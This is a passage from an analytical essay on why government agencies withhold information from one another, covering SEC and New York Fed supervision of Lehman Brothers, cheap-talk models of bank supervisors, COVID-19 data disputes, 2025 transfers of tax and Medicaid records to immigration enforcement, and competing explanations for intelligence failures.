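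Valukas also found no evidence that the SEC division supervising Lehman told the division responsible for company disclosures that there might be a problem with the figure Lehman had published. The supervisors may have kept quiet to preserve the firm's candour, or they may not have thought about disclosure at all. None of the officials Valukas interviewed gave candour as the reason.

Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman at the time, felt the conflict between supervising a firm and investigating it. Before March 2008 he avoided talking to the heads of the firms the SEC regulated, because the SEC might have to investigate them and he did not want to influence the outcome. After Bear Stearns collapsed, he spoke to Lehman's chief executive every couple of weeks. He told Valukas that events were moving too fast for such protocols.

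### The July memorandum

Cox and Bernanke, the Federal Reserve's chairman, personally negotiated the memorandum on sharing information, partly because of what Bernanke called "tricky" issues. One was whether the SEC could use information from the New York Fed to start an investigation. *Key Senators Assert Oversight of SEC-FED MOU on Investment Banks* (Hamilton, 2008) reports that Christopher Dodd and Richard Shelby, two senators responsible for overseeing the agencies, warned that the agreement must not interfere with Congress's own plans to reform financial regulation.

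The SEC and Federal Reserve's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2008), signed on 7 July, was not legally binding. Each side agreed to answer requests and promised to "endeavor to inform" the other, as soon as practicable, of issues that might affect the other's supervision. The $5 billion at JPMorgan was clearly such an issue, since checking the liquidity pool was one of the SEC's main tasks. But the promise applied only "to the extent practicable and as appropriate", which gave staff wide discretion to withhold information.

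The terms on confidentiality were much more detailed:

- The recipient had to keep the information secret, and to warn the provider of any subpoena or freedom of information request in time for it to object.
- The recipient could use the provider's opinions and analysis in an enforcement case only with the provider's written consent.
- The SEC could use facts that the Federal Reserve had obtained from Lehman in an enforcement case, but needed the Federal Reserve's consent to disclose them to anyone else.
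- Sharing would not waive any privilege, and the Federal Reserve invoked section 1821(t) for what it gave the SEC.

For information these terms did not cover, the agencies intended to keep handling problems through supervision and to turn to enforcement only if supervision proved inadequate. The reason they gave was their common interest in an "open flow of information" from the firms. This is the argument about candour, and the agencies had found a way to exchange information while still accepting it.

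The memorandum did leave one gap: if a New York Fed official had told the SEC what Lehman had disclosed about the JPMorgan pledge, the SEC could have used it against Lehman. An official worried that Lehman would become less candid might have hesitated. But the New York Fed staff who explained their silence to Valukas did not mention this worry.

### The reasons the agencies gave

New York Fed staff said they were only a potential lender and that regulating Lehman was the SEC's job. They did not think they had a duty to volunteer information, partly because the SEC did not always share with them. One said that "there was not a warm audience" for sharing between the two agencies. The SEC said it withheld its reviews because they were still drafts. None of these reasons depends on a promise of confidentiality to Lehman.

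Confidentiality may have mattered more before 7 July. The SEC learned of the Citibank deposit in June, when the agencies had not yet settled how each could use the other's information. But the lack of an agreement had not stopped them from cooperating on Lehman's liquidity in the spring, when they worked together on stress tests. The SEC also had a slightly better legal reason for caution than the New York Fed, since section 1821(t) did not protect privilege in the information the SEC passed on, but the SEC did not give this as its reason for refusing to share the reviews.

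Valukas also testified that the Federal Reserve might have had the skills to regulate Lehman but lacked the authority, while the SEC had the authority but perhaps not the skills. At its peak, the SEC programme had 24 staff for the five largest investment banks. Cox replied to criticism of their competence by noting that other agencies, including the Federal Reserve, kept hiring them away.

This division made sharing information more valuable, because the New York Fed could recognise a problem and the SEC could order Lehman to fix it. The division alone does not explain why staff kept quiet, but officials who can see a problem and have no power over the firm may start to think of the problem as somebody else's. The New York Fed's staff said something close to this.

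### The agencies' replies in April 2010

Bernanke disputed this picture at the House hearing in April 2010. He said that the agencies had generally cooperated quite well, with three telephone calls a day between the Federal Reserve, the SEC and Lehman. He called Valukas's examples of failures to share information "relatively minimal", and said that both agencies had independent access to everything they needed. When a congressman raised the "tricky" issues, Bernanke replied that these were legal issues and that the July agreement had settled them.

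The agencies did talk often, as Bernanke said, but his point about access misses what went wrong. The SEC could have asked Lehman the right question about JPMorgan. In late August it asked something close to it and got a misleading answer, while the New York Fed already knew the correct one. Valukas accepted that the chairmen had agreed to share information and that the stress tests were a joint effort, but maintained that the instruction to share had not reached the staff.

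Timothy Geithner, who had run the New York Fed in 2008 and was now Treasury Secretary, stressed that its staff had no authority to supervise Lehman when they went into the firm. Asked whether the New York Fed had known that Lehman was overstating its liquidity, he said he did not know if that was a fair statement, but the emails of 20 August suggest that the New York Fed did know.

Mary Schapiro, who had succeeded Cox at the SEC, conceded the most. She said that the programme had been understaffed and poorly managed, and that the SEC had never decided whether its purpose was to keep the firms sound or to enforce the disclosure rules. SEC staff had known about some of the encumbered assets but not others. They had told Lehman to leave some out of the figures it gave the SEC, but had not told it to correct its public statements.

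Sharing the $7 billion figure probably would not have saved Lehman. In May the New York Fed had calculated that Lehman would need another $84 billion to survive a run like the one on Bear Stearns, so its officials already knew that the bank was in danger. Bernanke said that even knowing about Repo 105 would not have materially changed their view. Valukas argued that officials who understood Lehman's position earlier could have pressed harder for a sale and might have had weeks instead of a weekend to prepare for the failure, but he did not claim that better regulation would have prevented it.

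### The council and the research office

At the hearing, Representative Spencer Bachus said that agencies could already share information without a new law. Representative Ed Perlmutter replied that regulators needed a council where they would be "forced to talk" about the largest firms, and Bachus agreed, saying that his side had proposed one too. The July memorandum supports Bachus on the legal point, but it also shows that permission alone does little to get agencies to share information.

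In July 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act created the Financial Stability Oversight Council. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and its members include the heads of the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the FDIC. Its duties include helping its members share information. It can ask them for data, and the Act authorises them to provide it without waiving any privilege. But the Act does not expressly order them to comply, so the council depends partly on knowing what to ask for and on its members' willingness to answer. The SEC and the New York Fed had the same difficulty in 2008.

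The Act also created the Office of Financial Research, part of the Treasury, to collect and standardise data for the council. The office can demand reports directly from financial firms, by subpoena if necessary, although it must first consult the firm's regulator and use existing data where possible. This power helps the office obtain figures that an agency withholds, but is less useful for obtaining an examiner's judgement, which only the examiner's agency has.

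For large banks, Congress did require agencies to share such judgements. The Act told the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the bank supervisors to show each other their draft examination reports and allow at least 30 days for comments. In June 2012 the agencies signed an agreement to coordinate their supervision (Federal Reserve, *Agencies sign Memorandum of Understanding on supervisory coordination*, 2012). An agency that must share its drafts cannot use the excuse the SEC gave the New York Fed in 2008, and the recipient does not need to guess that a draft exists.

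More recent steps have mostly concerned standard data. In February 2024 the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees derivatives markets, agreed on terms for sharing the confidential reports that hedge funds and other private funds file. In May 2024 the Office of Financial Research adopted a rule requiring large firms to report their privately negotiated repurchase agreements, a form of short-term borrowing that Lehman had relied on heavily. Regulators had lacked routine data on much of that market, so the rule addressed a failure to collect information more than a refusal to share it.

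These steps suggest that regulators can now share figures reported on standard forms more easily than they could in 2008. It is much harder to tell whether they also share examiners' opinions more freely, because those exchanges are confidential. The best evidence about Lehman came from internal emails and interviews, which outsiders rarely see unless a firm fails and an investigator has the power to demand them.

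## Mistrust of what the other agency will do

An agency may fear that another agency will leak its information, misread it, or use it for a purpose the first agency opposes. The 2008 memorandum restricted how the SEC could use what the Federal Reserve told it, because a recipient may use information in ways the holder would not.

Each fear calls for a different remedy. If the NSA worries that another agency will leak its intercepts, better security at that agency should reassure it. If a health agency worries that others will misinterpret its figures, it can send an explanation with them. Neither remedy helps when the agencies want different things. In Sales's example of the Russian spy, the CIA could trust the FBI to keep the secret and understand the file, but still fear that the FBI would arrest the spy.

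### How conflicting aims reduce honest reporting

An agency that distrusts the recipient's aims can also slant the information it shares. *Cooperation in international banking supervision* (Holthausen and Rønde, 2004) models this problem for a bank that operates in several countries. In the model, each national supervisor cares only about its own country, and the supervisors exchange information through "cheap talk", meaning messages that cost nothing to send and that the recipient cannot check.

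A simplified example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. A bank's home supervisor decides whether to close it. The host supervisor, in another country where the bank does business, knows how likely the bank is to fail. The home supervisor doesn't, and considers every probability from 0 to 100% equally likely. If the bank stays open and fails, each country loses 10. Closing it now costs the home country 4, so the home supervisor wants to close it if the chance of failure is above 40%. Closing it costs the host country 6, because more of its firms borrow from the bank, so the host supervisor wants to close it only if the chance is above 60%.

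If the true risk is 50%, an honest report would lead the home supervisor to close the bank. The host does not want that, so it calls the bank sound. The home supervisor expects this, so when it hears "sound", it concludes that the risk is between 0 and 60%, or 30% on average, and leaves the bank open. The report is still useful, but the home supervisor can no longer tell a risk of 10% from one of 55%.

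If the host would lose 9 from a closure, it reports that the bank is sound whenever the risk is below 90%. Banks reported as sound then have an average risk of 45%. The home supervisor's limit is lower than that, so it closes the bank whatever the host reports.

| Host's loss from closure | Host reports "sound" below | Average risk behind that report | Home supervisor's response | Both countries' expected loss | Lowest possible loss |
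|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 20% | Follows the report | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 6 | 60% | 30% | Follows the report | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| 9 | 90% | 45% | Closes regardless | 13.0 | 8.8 |

So a modest conflict does little damage here, but a large one makes communication worthless. The host suffers most. If it could prove the bank's true condition, the home supervisor would close the bank only when the risk exceeded 40%, and the host's expected loss would fall from 9 to 6.2. The host would have to open its files to prove this, because it would have a reason to lie whenever the risk was between 40% and 90%. The FDIC had a similar reason to want Washington Mutual's loan files and not just OTS's working papers about them.

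Holthausen and Rønde use a model to show that supervisors cannot make the ideal decision about closing a bank unless their interests match perfectly, and that results improve as their interests get closer. The bank can also exploit the conflict between supervisors by choosing where to invest so that it avoids closure. In a later version of the paper, they add that the supervisors close some banks that should stay open and leave open others that should close.

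They also find that giving the decision to a supranational supervisor with no information of its own can help, especially when national interests are far apart. In the last row of the table, for example, a supervisor that counted both countries' losses would close the bank only if the risk exceeded 65%. It would therefore believe a "sound" report with an average risk of 45%, and the expected loss would fall from 13 to 9.4.

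Beck and Wagner (2013), in *Supranational Supervision*, ask whether central control suits countries with different needs, while Holthausen and Rønde ask whether the decision-maker will get honest information. Their conclusions seem opposed because they address these different problems. Beck and Wagner conclude that supranational supervision is more likely to help when countries face similar costs from a bank failure. Both problems can be present at once, so a wide conflict of interest makes a neutral decision-maker more useful but also harder for the two sides to accept.

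Another solution is to change the countries' interests. If the home country promised in advance to pay 2.5 of the host's loss of 9, closure would cost each country 6.5, and the host would have no reason to mislead. The home country's expected loss would rise slightly, from 4 to 4.4, so the host would need to offer something in return. Beck and Wagner note that supervisors in the Nordic and Baltic countries have agreed in advance on how to share such burdens. American and European supervisors, by contrast, first cooperated on plans for the failure of the largest banks but then grew more suspicious of one another. *Cross border banking supervision* (D'Hulster, 2011) argues that promoting good practice in the groups where supervisors meet will not resolve such conflicts.

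Evidence from real banks is limited. A review by the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) describes research that linked more supervisory cooperation to greater bank stability, but only among smaller cross-border banks. The cooperation may not have caused the stability, because supervisors may cooperate more readily over banks that are already easy to supervise.

### Repeated dealing

Agencies that expect to deal with each other for years have a reason to keep their agreements even when their aims differ. Suppose a recipient gains 3 a year from using a holder's records as agreed, or 10 in a year when it misuses them. Suppose also that the holder always discovers misuse and then stops sharing. If the relationship has a 90% chance of surviving each year, honest use is worth 30 in total (3 divided by 0.1), compared with 10 for misuse. If the chance is 50%, honest use is worth 6, and the recipient gains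 more by misusing the records.

The promise is therefore less reliable shortly before an election, during a temporary programme, or when new leaders do not care about their predecessors' reputation. Competition for future budgets had the opposite effect in Tai's model, so a long relationship should help most where the agencies do not compete for the same money.

One breach can outweigh years of good conduct because it is much more informative than a year without one. Suppose a reliable recipient breaches an agreement in 1% of years and an unreliable one in 50%. A holder that was 90% sure a recipient was reliable should be only about 15% sure after a single breach, and would need six years without another to regain its earlier confidence. But a holder that has stopped sharing gives the recipient no chance to behave well, so its confidence may never recover.

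Two projects in New York State show how much agencies' past dealings with one another can matter. Pardo, Cresswell and colleagues (2006) studied both in *Knowledge sharing in cross-boundary information system development in the public sector*, while working at a university centre that helped to run them. In the first, the state comptroller's office wanted to redesign the accounting system that all state agencies used. Its staff had worked with these agencies for years, and many were on first-name terms. People from the agencies came to 13 workshops and talked openly about what they needed, once the office had assured them that it had not already decided on the new system.

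The second project belonged to the state's property tax office, which wanted local assessors in more than 900 municipalities to revalue property every year using statistical models. The office needed to know how the assessors worked. It had spent years supervising them, and relations were bad. Some assessors hid their difficulties for fear of looking incompetent, and many suspected that the plan was a hidden way for counties to take over their jobs. The state offered up to $5 per property, but the money went to the municipality, which might not pass it on to the assessor. Tax office officials in turn doubted the assessors' goodwill. Pardo and colleagues call the result a "downward spiral".

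The assessors also had less to gain and more to lose than the accountants, so trust alone cannot explain the difference in outcome. Pardo and colleagues think these factors interact, because people who trust the other side expect it to deliver its rewards but not carry out its threats. That seems right, and it means that paying a mistrustful agency to share may produce less sharing than paying a trusting one the same amount.

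### The hospital data order of July 2020

In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, American hospitals reported their patients and free beds to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, through its network for tracking infections caught in hospital. In April 2020 the CDC's parent department, Health and Human Services, launched its own system, HHS Protect, and hired the company TeleTracking to collect hospital data for it. On 10 July the department told hospitals to stop reporting to the CDC, effective 15 July.

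*HHS's Collection of Hospital Capacity Data* (2021), a GAO audit for Congress, reports that the department gave two main reasons: the CDC's data were incomplete, and the CDC would have taken too long to add questions about remdesivir, a scarce drug that the government was distributing to hospitals. In a statement carried by Alabama Public Radio, the department said that the CDC's voluntary system had data from only 85% of hospitals, when the response needed data from all of them.

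Critics distrusted both the new system and the people who would control it. Tom Frieden, a former CDC director, complained that the administration had given the data to "an unproven, commercial entity" instead of strengthening the CDC's system (Medical Xpress, 2020). State officials worried about transparency, according to NASHP's *States Raise Concerns about Moving Critical COVID-19 Reporting Data from CDC*.

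The first weeks seemed to bear them out. ProPublica's *How Many People in the US Are Hospitalized With COVID-19* described how outsiders could not tell how many patients were in hospital while infections were soaring. Two weeks after the change, the founder of a tracking website complained that the promised daily updates had never appeared. The new figures also did not cover every hospital. But a rushed changeover explains these failures at least as well as an attempt to hide bad news. The department admitted to Talking Points Memo, in *HHS’ Last-Minute Order To Hospitals On COVID Data Created Weeks Of Chaos*, that hospitals had little time to prepare.

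The department could also make hospitals comply, because it had tied their access to some COVID-19 treatments to the submission of data (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2020). That probably improved reporting, but such a threat does little to build trust.

By the following summer the department had used the data to send staff or supplies to 40 states. But the public health groups GAO interviewed still relied on state and local figures, partly because these were more detailed. Department officials and outside groups agreed that better communication would have helped. The department mistrusted the CDC's competence more than its aims, and responded by bypassing the agency.

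### The states that would not send names

When vaccination began in December 2020, the CDC wanted a record of every dose. Its *Data Use and Sharing Agreement*, a template for the states and other authorities that kept vaccination registers, asked for names and other identifying details. The CDC said it needed these to check that people got their second dose, to monitor safety and effectiveness, and to avoid counting anyone twice. States had to sign an agreement to take part in the federal vaccination programme, according to the California Department of Public Health's *California Data Use and Sharing Agreement*.

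Several states objected. New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, feared that the vaccination records would reach Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the part of Homeland Security that finds and deports people, and that undocumented immigrants would therefore avoid vaccination. In a letter to the federal government, quoted in 94.3 Lite FM's *Cuomo Slams Trump’s COVID-19 Vaccine Plan*, he linked this fear to an earlier dispute. Homeland Security had shut New Yorkers out of its Trusted Traveler programmes, which speed up border crossings, after the state restricted access to its driving records. That dispute concerned different records, but the department and the suspected purpose were the same.

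The CDC had already answered part of this objection. It told the states, in a Q&A about its *Data Use and Sharing Agreement* (2020), that nobody could use the data against the people vaccinated for any prosecution or enforcement, "including, but not limited to, immigration enforcement". CDC staff would not see the names, because a contractor would run a clearinghouse that removed them before passing on the rest of the data.

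But the template let the CDC and the health department disclose identifying details where this was "allowed or required by applicable law". States that trusted the federal government could regard this as routine legal language, but others could reasonably ask what a future administration might decide the law allowed.

The states then negotiated separately. On 9 December, Cuomo announced that the CDC had agreed to change New York's agreement, according to the civil liberties group NYCLU (2020). Minnesota would send only records without identifying details, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *State officials express privacy concerns over CDC's call for COVID-19 vaccine data*. The law firm Proskauer explained that California would give only a person's year of birth, sex and county of vaccination. The Congressional Research Service's *Tracking COVID-19 Vaccines* (2021) reports that all 64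 authorities had signed agreements that addressed their particular concerns by late January 2021.

These compromises got the programme started, but records without names are harder to join. Someone who had a first dose in New York and a second in New Jersey could appear in the national figures as two people with one dose each. The CDC had wanted names in order to prevent this problem. It acknowledged in *Data Definitions for COVID-19 Vaccinations in the United States* (2022) that its counts might include too many first doses and too few later ones. In December 2021 it lowered the maximum coverage it would display from 99.9% to 95%, partly because of doses it could not link. The CDC did not blame the states that had refused to send names, and there were other causes, including part-time residents missing from the census figures.

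### Fear that others would misread the figures

The CDC also withheld data. In February 2022 the New York Times reported that the agency had published only a tiny fraction of what it had collected. It had figures on COVID-19 hospital patients by age, race and vaccination status, but had kept most of them from the public for more than a year. When it published data on how well boosters worked in adults under 65, it left out those aged 18 to 49, so the outside experts who advised the federal health agencies had to use numbers from Israel.

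In *CDC Isn't Publishing Large Portions of the COVID-19 Data It Collects*, a CDC spokesperson confirmed to Mandavilli that the agency held back data partly because it feared misinterpretation. People might take infections among the vaccinated as proof that the vaccines did not work. That misreading had already occurred in 2021, when three quarters of those infected in a Massachusetts outbreak turned out to be vaccinated.

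When most people have had a vaccine, a high share of patients will be vaccinated even if the vaccine is effective. If 900 people in a town of 1,000 are vaccinated, and 10% of the unvaccinated and 4% of the vaccinated catch the virus, there will be 10 unvaccinated cases and 36 vaccinated ones. The vaccine has cut the risk by more than half, but 78% of the people infected are vaccinated.

A state epidemiologist can do this calculation, so the fear of misreading is a poor reason to withhold such figures from another health agency. The fear is a better reason if the agency holding the figures expects the recipient to publish or leak them. Even then, the experts Mandavilli interviewed thought the CDC should have released the data with an explanation, because people also draw wrong conclusions from missing data. Public health officials in Scotland agreed with the CDC and stopped publishing hospital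 figures by vaccination status that same month.

Fear of misreading was also only one of several explanations. The CDC said the data were not yet ready, noted that they covered about 10% of the population, and blamed outdated computers. That sample was no smaller than the one it had used for influenza for years. A letter published by the House Oversight Committee (2022) questioned the explanation about computers, since the CDC had received more than $1 billion to modernise them. Some of the data had also reached other agencies. The CDC's state partners could see its measurements of the virus in wastewater before the public could.

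### When the feared use happens

On 20 March 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14243, on eliminating "information silos". It required agency heads to give designated federal officials access to all unclassified records, as far as the law allowed, and to share and combine those records across agencies. It was also meant to give the federal government access to data from state programmes that received federal money. The stated purpose was to find waste, fraud and abuse, and separate databases make it harder to notice such problems as two states paying benefits to the same person. But some of the transfers that followed were for immigration enforcement.

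In April 2025 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agreed to help ICE find people who were in the country illegally. For decades the IRS had encouraged such people to file tax returns and told them their information would stay confidential. ICE asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS supplied roughly 47,000.

Courts disagreed over whether the IRS could share addresses with ICE. Tax law lets the IRS give some information to criminal investigators, but the request must already include the person's name and address. In November 2025 a federal judge in Washington, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, suspended the arrangement. In February 2026 she found that the IRS had broken the law more than 42,000 times by disclosing addresses when ICE's requests did not meet that condition. The same week, an appeals court hearing a different case declined to block the agreement itself,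 because it thought the law probably allowed the IRS to share addresses. The agreement may therefore be lawful as written even if the agencies broke the law in carrying it out.

The case of Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes, is closer to what Cuomo had feared. States run the programme and send enrolment records to the federal health department, which helps pay for it. In June 2025 the department passed records from California, Illinois, Washington State and the District of Columbia to Homeland Security. Twenty states sued, and in August a federal judge, Vince Chhabria, temporarily barred the use of their records for immigration enforcement. In late December he narrowed the ban, allowing ICE to receive basic details such as addresses and immigration status from January 2026, but not more sensitive health information, as the case continued.

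The states' suspicion was reasonable, because the same health department later gave the same recipient health programme records for the purpose the states had named. The promise made to the states in November 2020 was weak because it depended on policy, and the officials who made it could not bind those who took office in 2025. These events do not show that anyone misused the vaccination records of 2020.

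There is some evidence that states then withheld more. In May 2025 the Agriculture Department, citing the executive order, asked every state for detailed records of people who received food assistance. More than 20 states refused and sued, and in October a federal judge temporarily barred the department from withholding money from them for refusing. Most states that complied had Republican leaders and most that refused had Democratic ones, so political loyalty explains part of the pattern. But many of the states that refused were already suing over the use of Medicaid records, and they feared the food assistance records would be used the same way.

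It is harder to tell whether individuals supplied less information. Bloomberg Law's *Tracking the Vaccinated by Name, Race Challenges Privacy Laws* reported advocates' warnings during the vaccination campaign that sharing data between agencies could keep immigrants from seeking vaccines and medical care. Falling enrolment or fewer tax returns after 2025 would be consistent with fear of data sharing, but deportations, departures and new eligibility rules for benefits would have the same effect. A fair test would compare people who had reason to fear the transfers with similar people who did not, but the first group is the least likely to answer a government survey.

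### Purpose limits, audit logs and neutral intermediaries

A purpose limit restricts what the recipient may do with the information. It directly addresses an agency's fear that the recipient will use the information in a way the agency opposes, and its strength depends on who can change it. The CDC's assurance about immigration enforcement was a statement by the recipient. The limits on tax records are in an Act of Congress, so a judge could enforce them against the IRS, but only after the IRS had disclosed tens of thousands of addresses. A law can also contain wider exceptions than the public realises, as the appeals court's decision suggests.

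Audit logs, such as the record of queries that the 9/11 Commission proposed, make misuse easier to discover, and they can deter it without catching every case. In the earlier example, where misuse was worth 10 a year and honest use 3, a recipient with a 90% chance of keeping the relationship each year will use the information honestly if the holder has at least a 26% chance of detecting misuse in any year. Logs are most useful against an employee who looks up a neighbour, or against an agency that wants to keep its access. They are much less useful when the recipient's leaders have ordered the new use and are willing to defend it in public, as they did in 2025.

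A neutral intermediary can hold the records or run the exchange so that neither side has to trust the other, but it is difficult to find one that both sides regard as neutral. The university centre in New York reassured state agencies, but it was part of the state government, so local assessors did not automatically accept it. The contractor that ran the CDC's clearinghouse worked for the federal government, which some states distrusted.

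Technology can reduce how much the intermediary knows. The CDC planned to offer a method that replaces each person's name and details with a scrambled code. Two states that scramble the same details in the same way get the same code, so the CDC could see that two doses went to one person without learning who it was. The method was not yet in use when the Congressional Research Service described it in January 2021, a month after vaccination began. The states would still have had to trust whoever controlled the scrambling process, because that party could run a list of names through it and look for matches.

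California and Minnesota withheld the names from the CDC, so Homeland Security could not have obtained them there. Of the available protections, this one depended least on anyone's promises. The drawback was that, in the national count, one person's second dose could be mistaken for another person's first.

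## How much of the failure do incentives explain?

Officials at the CIA, the New York Fed and the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) all withheld information that another agency could have used. That does not show how much they contributed to the harm that followed, or whether they acted out of self-interest. Such failures have at least four other possible explanations: the agencies' systems could not exchange files, they were not legally allowed to share, nobody had collected the information, or its meaning became clear only afterward.

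### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Where sharing should fail | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Incompatible systems | Between agencies with different systems, whether or not they are rivals | Connecting the systems |
| Missing legal authority | Wherever the law forbids sharing or does not clearly allow it | Changing the law |
| Information nobody collected | Everywhere, because no agency has the record | Better collection |
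| Meaning clear only in hindsight | Nowhere in particular, because the record may have reached people who missed its importance | Better analysis, up to a point |
| Incentives | Mostly between rivals, or where staff risk blame | Changing the rewards, the penalties or who decides |

If incentives matter, agencies should withhold more as rivalry grows, and keep withholding after technical and legal barriers are gone. Several cases fit the second prediction. New York Fed staff did not tell the SEC what they knew about Lehman's liquidity, although the two agencies had signed an agreement to share information. Most English GP practices did not release records to UK Biobank even after the regulator confirmed that the patients' consent was valid.

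Washington Mutual is a better test of the first prediction, because OTS became less willing to share information once the FDIC was only the insurer, even though the rules on access had not changed. But the bank moved into riskier lending at the same time, which could also explain OTS's reluctance.

Continued withholding is by itself weak evidence that incentives are the cause. Staff who do not know that another agency needs a record will also fail to share it, even with a good network and a clear law.

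### Not knowing how, or having other work to do

Garicano and Rayo (2015), in *Why organizations fail*, sort organisational failures into two kinds. Either people do not want to act together, which is an incentive problem, or they do not know how to. Economists call the second kind bounded rationality, meaning people have limited time and ability to reason and communicate.

Garicano and Rayo treat the FBI's failure to share information before September 2001 as an incentive problem, but a milder one than a turf war. A field agent could pursue leads in their own cases or work with other offices to look for wider patterns. The bureau rewarded arrests and convictions, which it could easily count, but it could not easily measure an agent's contribution to spotting a pattern. An agent might therefore share very little even without resenting anyone or fearing punishment.

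In one model, two agents can work on a joint task or on their own cases. The joint task fails unless both take part, and if it succeeds they split its value equally. Suppose the joint task is worth 10, the first agent's own case is worth 6 and the second's is worth 1. The organisation would prefer the joint task, because the two separate cases are worth only 7 together. But the first agent would get 5 from the joint task and 6 from their own case, so they decline the joint task.

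A manager could order both agents to do the joint task, but does not know what their separate cases are worth and will sometimes interrupt more valuable work. If each case is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, a standing order does better than letting the agents choose only when the joint task is worth more than √5 − 1, or about 1.24. That is about a quarter more than the two separate cases' average combined value of 1. An order to share everything has a similar weakness if sharing takes much time.

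*Intelligence Failures* (Garicano and Posner, 2005) applies the same branch of economics to the September 2001 attacks and to the mistaken belief that Saddam Hussein had kept weapons of mass destruction. Before the attacks, American agencies failed to combine the information they had. Most of them agreed about Iraq's weapons and were wrong, so a lack of sharing can hardly be the whole explanation. Posner, a federal judge, argued elsewhere that the 9/11 Commission had identified no current obstacle to the flow of information about Islamist terrorism. That seems too strong, given how much the Commission wrote about officials' resistance to sharing.

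### Signals that look clear afterwards

Before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, American intelligence could read secret Japanese codes, and Washington could usually predict Japan's diplomatic moves and military deployments. But according to *Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter, 1962), the classic study of hindsight, the clues to the attack were scattered among several agencies. Some were lost among signals that pointed to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. Ordinary bureaucracy slowed others, and security rules kept the rest from being shared. So even in this account, withholding explains a limited part of the failure.

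Clues look much clearer after an attack than before it. Suppose agencies receive 10,000 reports of possible attacks a year, and 10 of them concern a real one. An analyst who flags 90% of those 10 and 5% of the rest will flag about 509 reports, of which only 9, or fewer than 2%, concern the real attack. After the attack, an investigator who already knows the target will quickly find those 9 and wonder why nobody acted.

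Sharing helps if another agency's records allow the analyst to rule out false reports. If those records cut the error rate from 5% to 1%, about 8% of the flagged reports are real, which still leaves 11 false alarms for every real report. If the other agency only sends more reports of the same quality, the proportion of real reports does not change and the analyst has more to read. The information may also get worse as agencies pass it along. Sims and Gallucci (2010), in *Why intelligence sharing can't always make us safer*, compare sharing to the game of Telephone, in which players drop or garble parts of a message.

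Betts (1978) is more pessimistic. He argues in *Analysis, War, and Decision* that reorganising agencies cannot prevent major failures, because most of them come from the psychology of leaders, who often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. Israel's commanders thought war more likely in May 1973 than in October, when it came. The chief of staff was right in October but could not persuade his colleagues after being wrong in May, a failure that did not require anyone to hide information. Betts also doubts that rewards and penalties for analysts would help much, because he expects such remedies to create new problems or take more time than leaders have. He adds that as a junior member of the National Security Council's staff, he never had time to read all the intelligence relevant to his work.

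Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, draws from Betts's work the propositions that accurate signals always exist before a major failure and that failures are inevitable anyway. If that is right, investigators will always find an accurate signal in somebody's files, and finding one is poor evidence that better sharing would have prevented the disaster.

Betts's argument works better for general warnings than for specific leads. American leaders heard in the summer of 2001 that al Qaeda was planning something, and more sharing might not have changed what they did. The search for Khaled al Mihdhar was different, because the agent on the Cole case who asked to join it already understood why it mattered. Confusion about the rules might explain why a colleague turned him down, but hindsight does not.

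### What officials report in surveys

In *Interagency information sharing*, Dawes (1996) surveyed state government managers in New York. More than eight in ten judged sharing between agencies moderately to highly beneficial, so ignorance of the benefits does not seem to be the main obstacle. But they also had specific concerns about the risks to their professions, programmes and organisations. This fits the incentive account, since a manager who expects the public to gain and their own agency to lose could well answer this way, but a manager who shares everything could also give the same answers.

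Pardo, Gil-Garcia and colleagues (2009) asked a larger set of questions in *Factors Influencing Government Cross-Boundary Information Sharing*, a University at Albany study. In February and March 2008, they surveyed public health and criminal justice officials across the United States. They invited people who had worked on sharing projects or held relevant posts, so the sample was not random. Of the 617 people in the final sample, 173 (28%) completed the survey. Each chose the project they knew best from the previous five years and rated statements about it from 1 (not at all) to 7 (to a great extent).

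| Statement about the project | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality needs were met | 6.18 |
| Participants worked on it willingly | 5.68 |
| Participants trusted each other | 5.53 |
| Confidentiality was an issue | 5.33 |
| Participants had incentives to take part | 4.99 |
| The technical infrastructure was adequate | 4.74 |
| Participants knew the other organisations' policies | 3.72 |
| Existing legislation made the project possible | 3.11 |
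| Existing legislation interfered | 1.91 |

The responses give little support to the legal explanation. Few respondents thought legislation had got in the way, although earlier case studies by the same research centre had found that it sometimes made it hard to extend authority or share resources across agencies. The responses fit bounded rationality better. Only 10% said participants knew a considerable amount about the other organisations' policies, technology and management, which surprised the researchers. An official who knows so little about another agency may not realise that it needs a record.

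The scores show how common each condition was, not how much it mattered. Comparing completed projects with abandoned ones comes closer to showing that. Respondents reported more support from executives, better leadership and more willing participants in the completed projects, as one would expect if the incentive account were right. But people may remember their colleagues on a successful project as more willing than they were, and failure can make people unwilling.

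The survey also missed agencies that refused to start a project, because every respondent described one that existed. Of these respondents, 68% called their project a success to a considerable or great extent. The low response rate could account for much of that optimism. If only half of those invited had a success to report, and 38% of that half replied compared with 18% of the other half, 68% of the 173 replies would describe a success. Selfish motives are also hard to measure with a survey. An official who withheld a file to protect turf is likely to cite confidentiality instead, and may believe that was the reason.

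### Comparing agencies that chose differently

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by studying what agencies did. Pardo and colleagues did this with the two New York State projects, on a new accounting system and on yearly property valuations, which they picked from seven cases because they expected the outcomes to differ. Both projects took place in the same state over the same period, which rules out some other explanations. But incentives, risks and trust all favoured the same project, so the comparison cannot show which mattered most.

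A study of California water agencies covers far more cases. A 2014 state law required local bodies to form new agencies by 2017 to manage groundwater. A water district or city could form one alone, join with a few neighbours, or join a single agency for the whole underground basin. A basin-wide agency matched the extent of the problem, but joining one meant accepting joint decisions that might later go against the district or city. An and Tang studied 107 of these choices using public records and a statewide survey of groundwater managers. They used a probit regression, a method for yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate how each factor changed the probability of joining the basin-wide agency.

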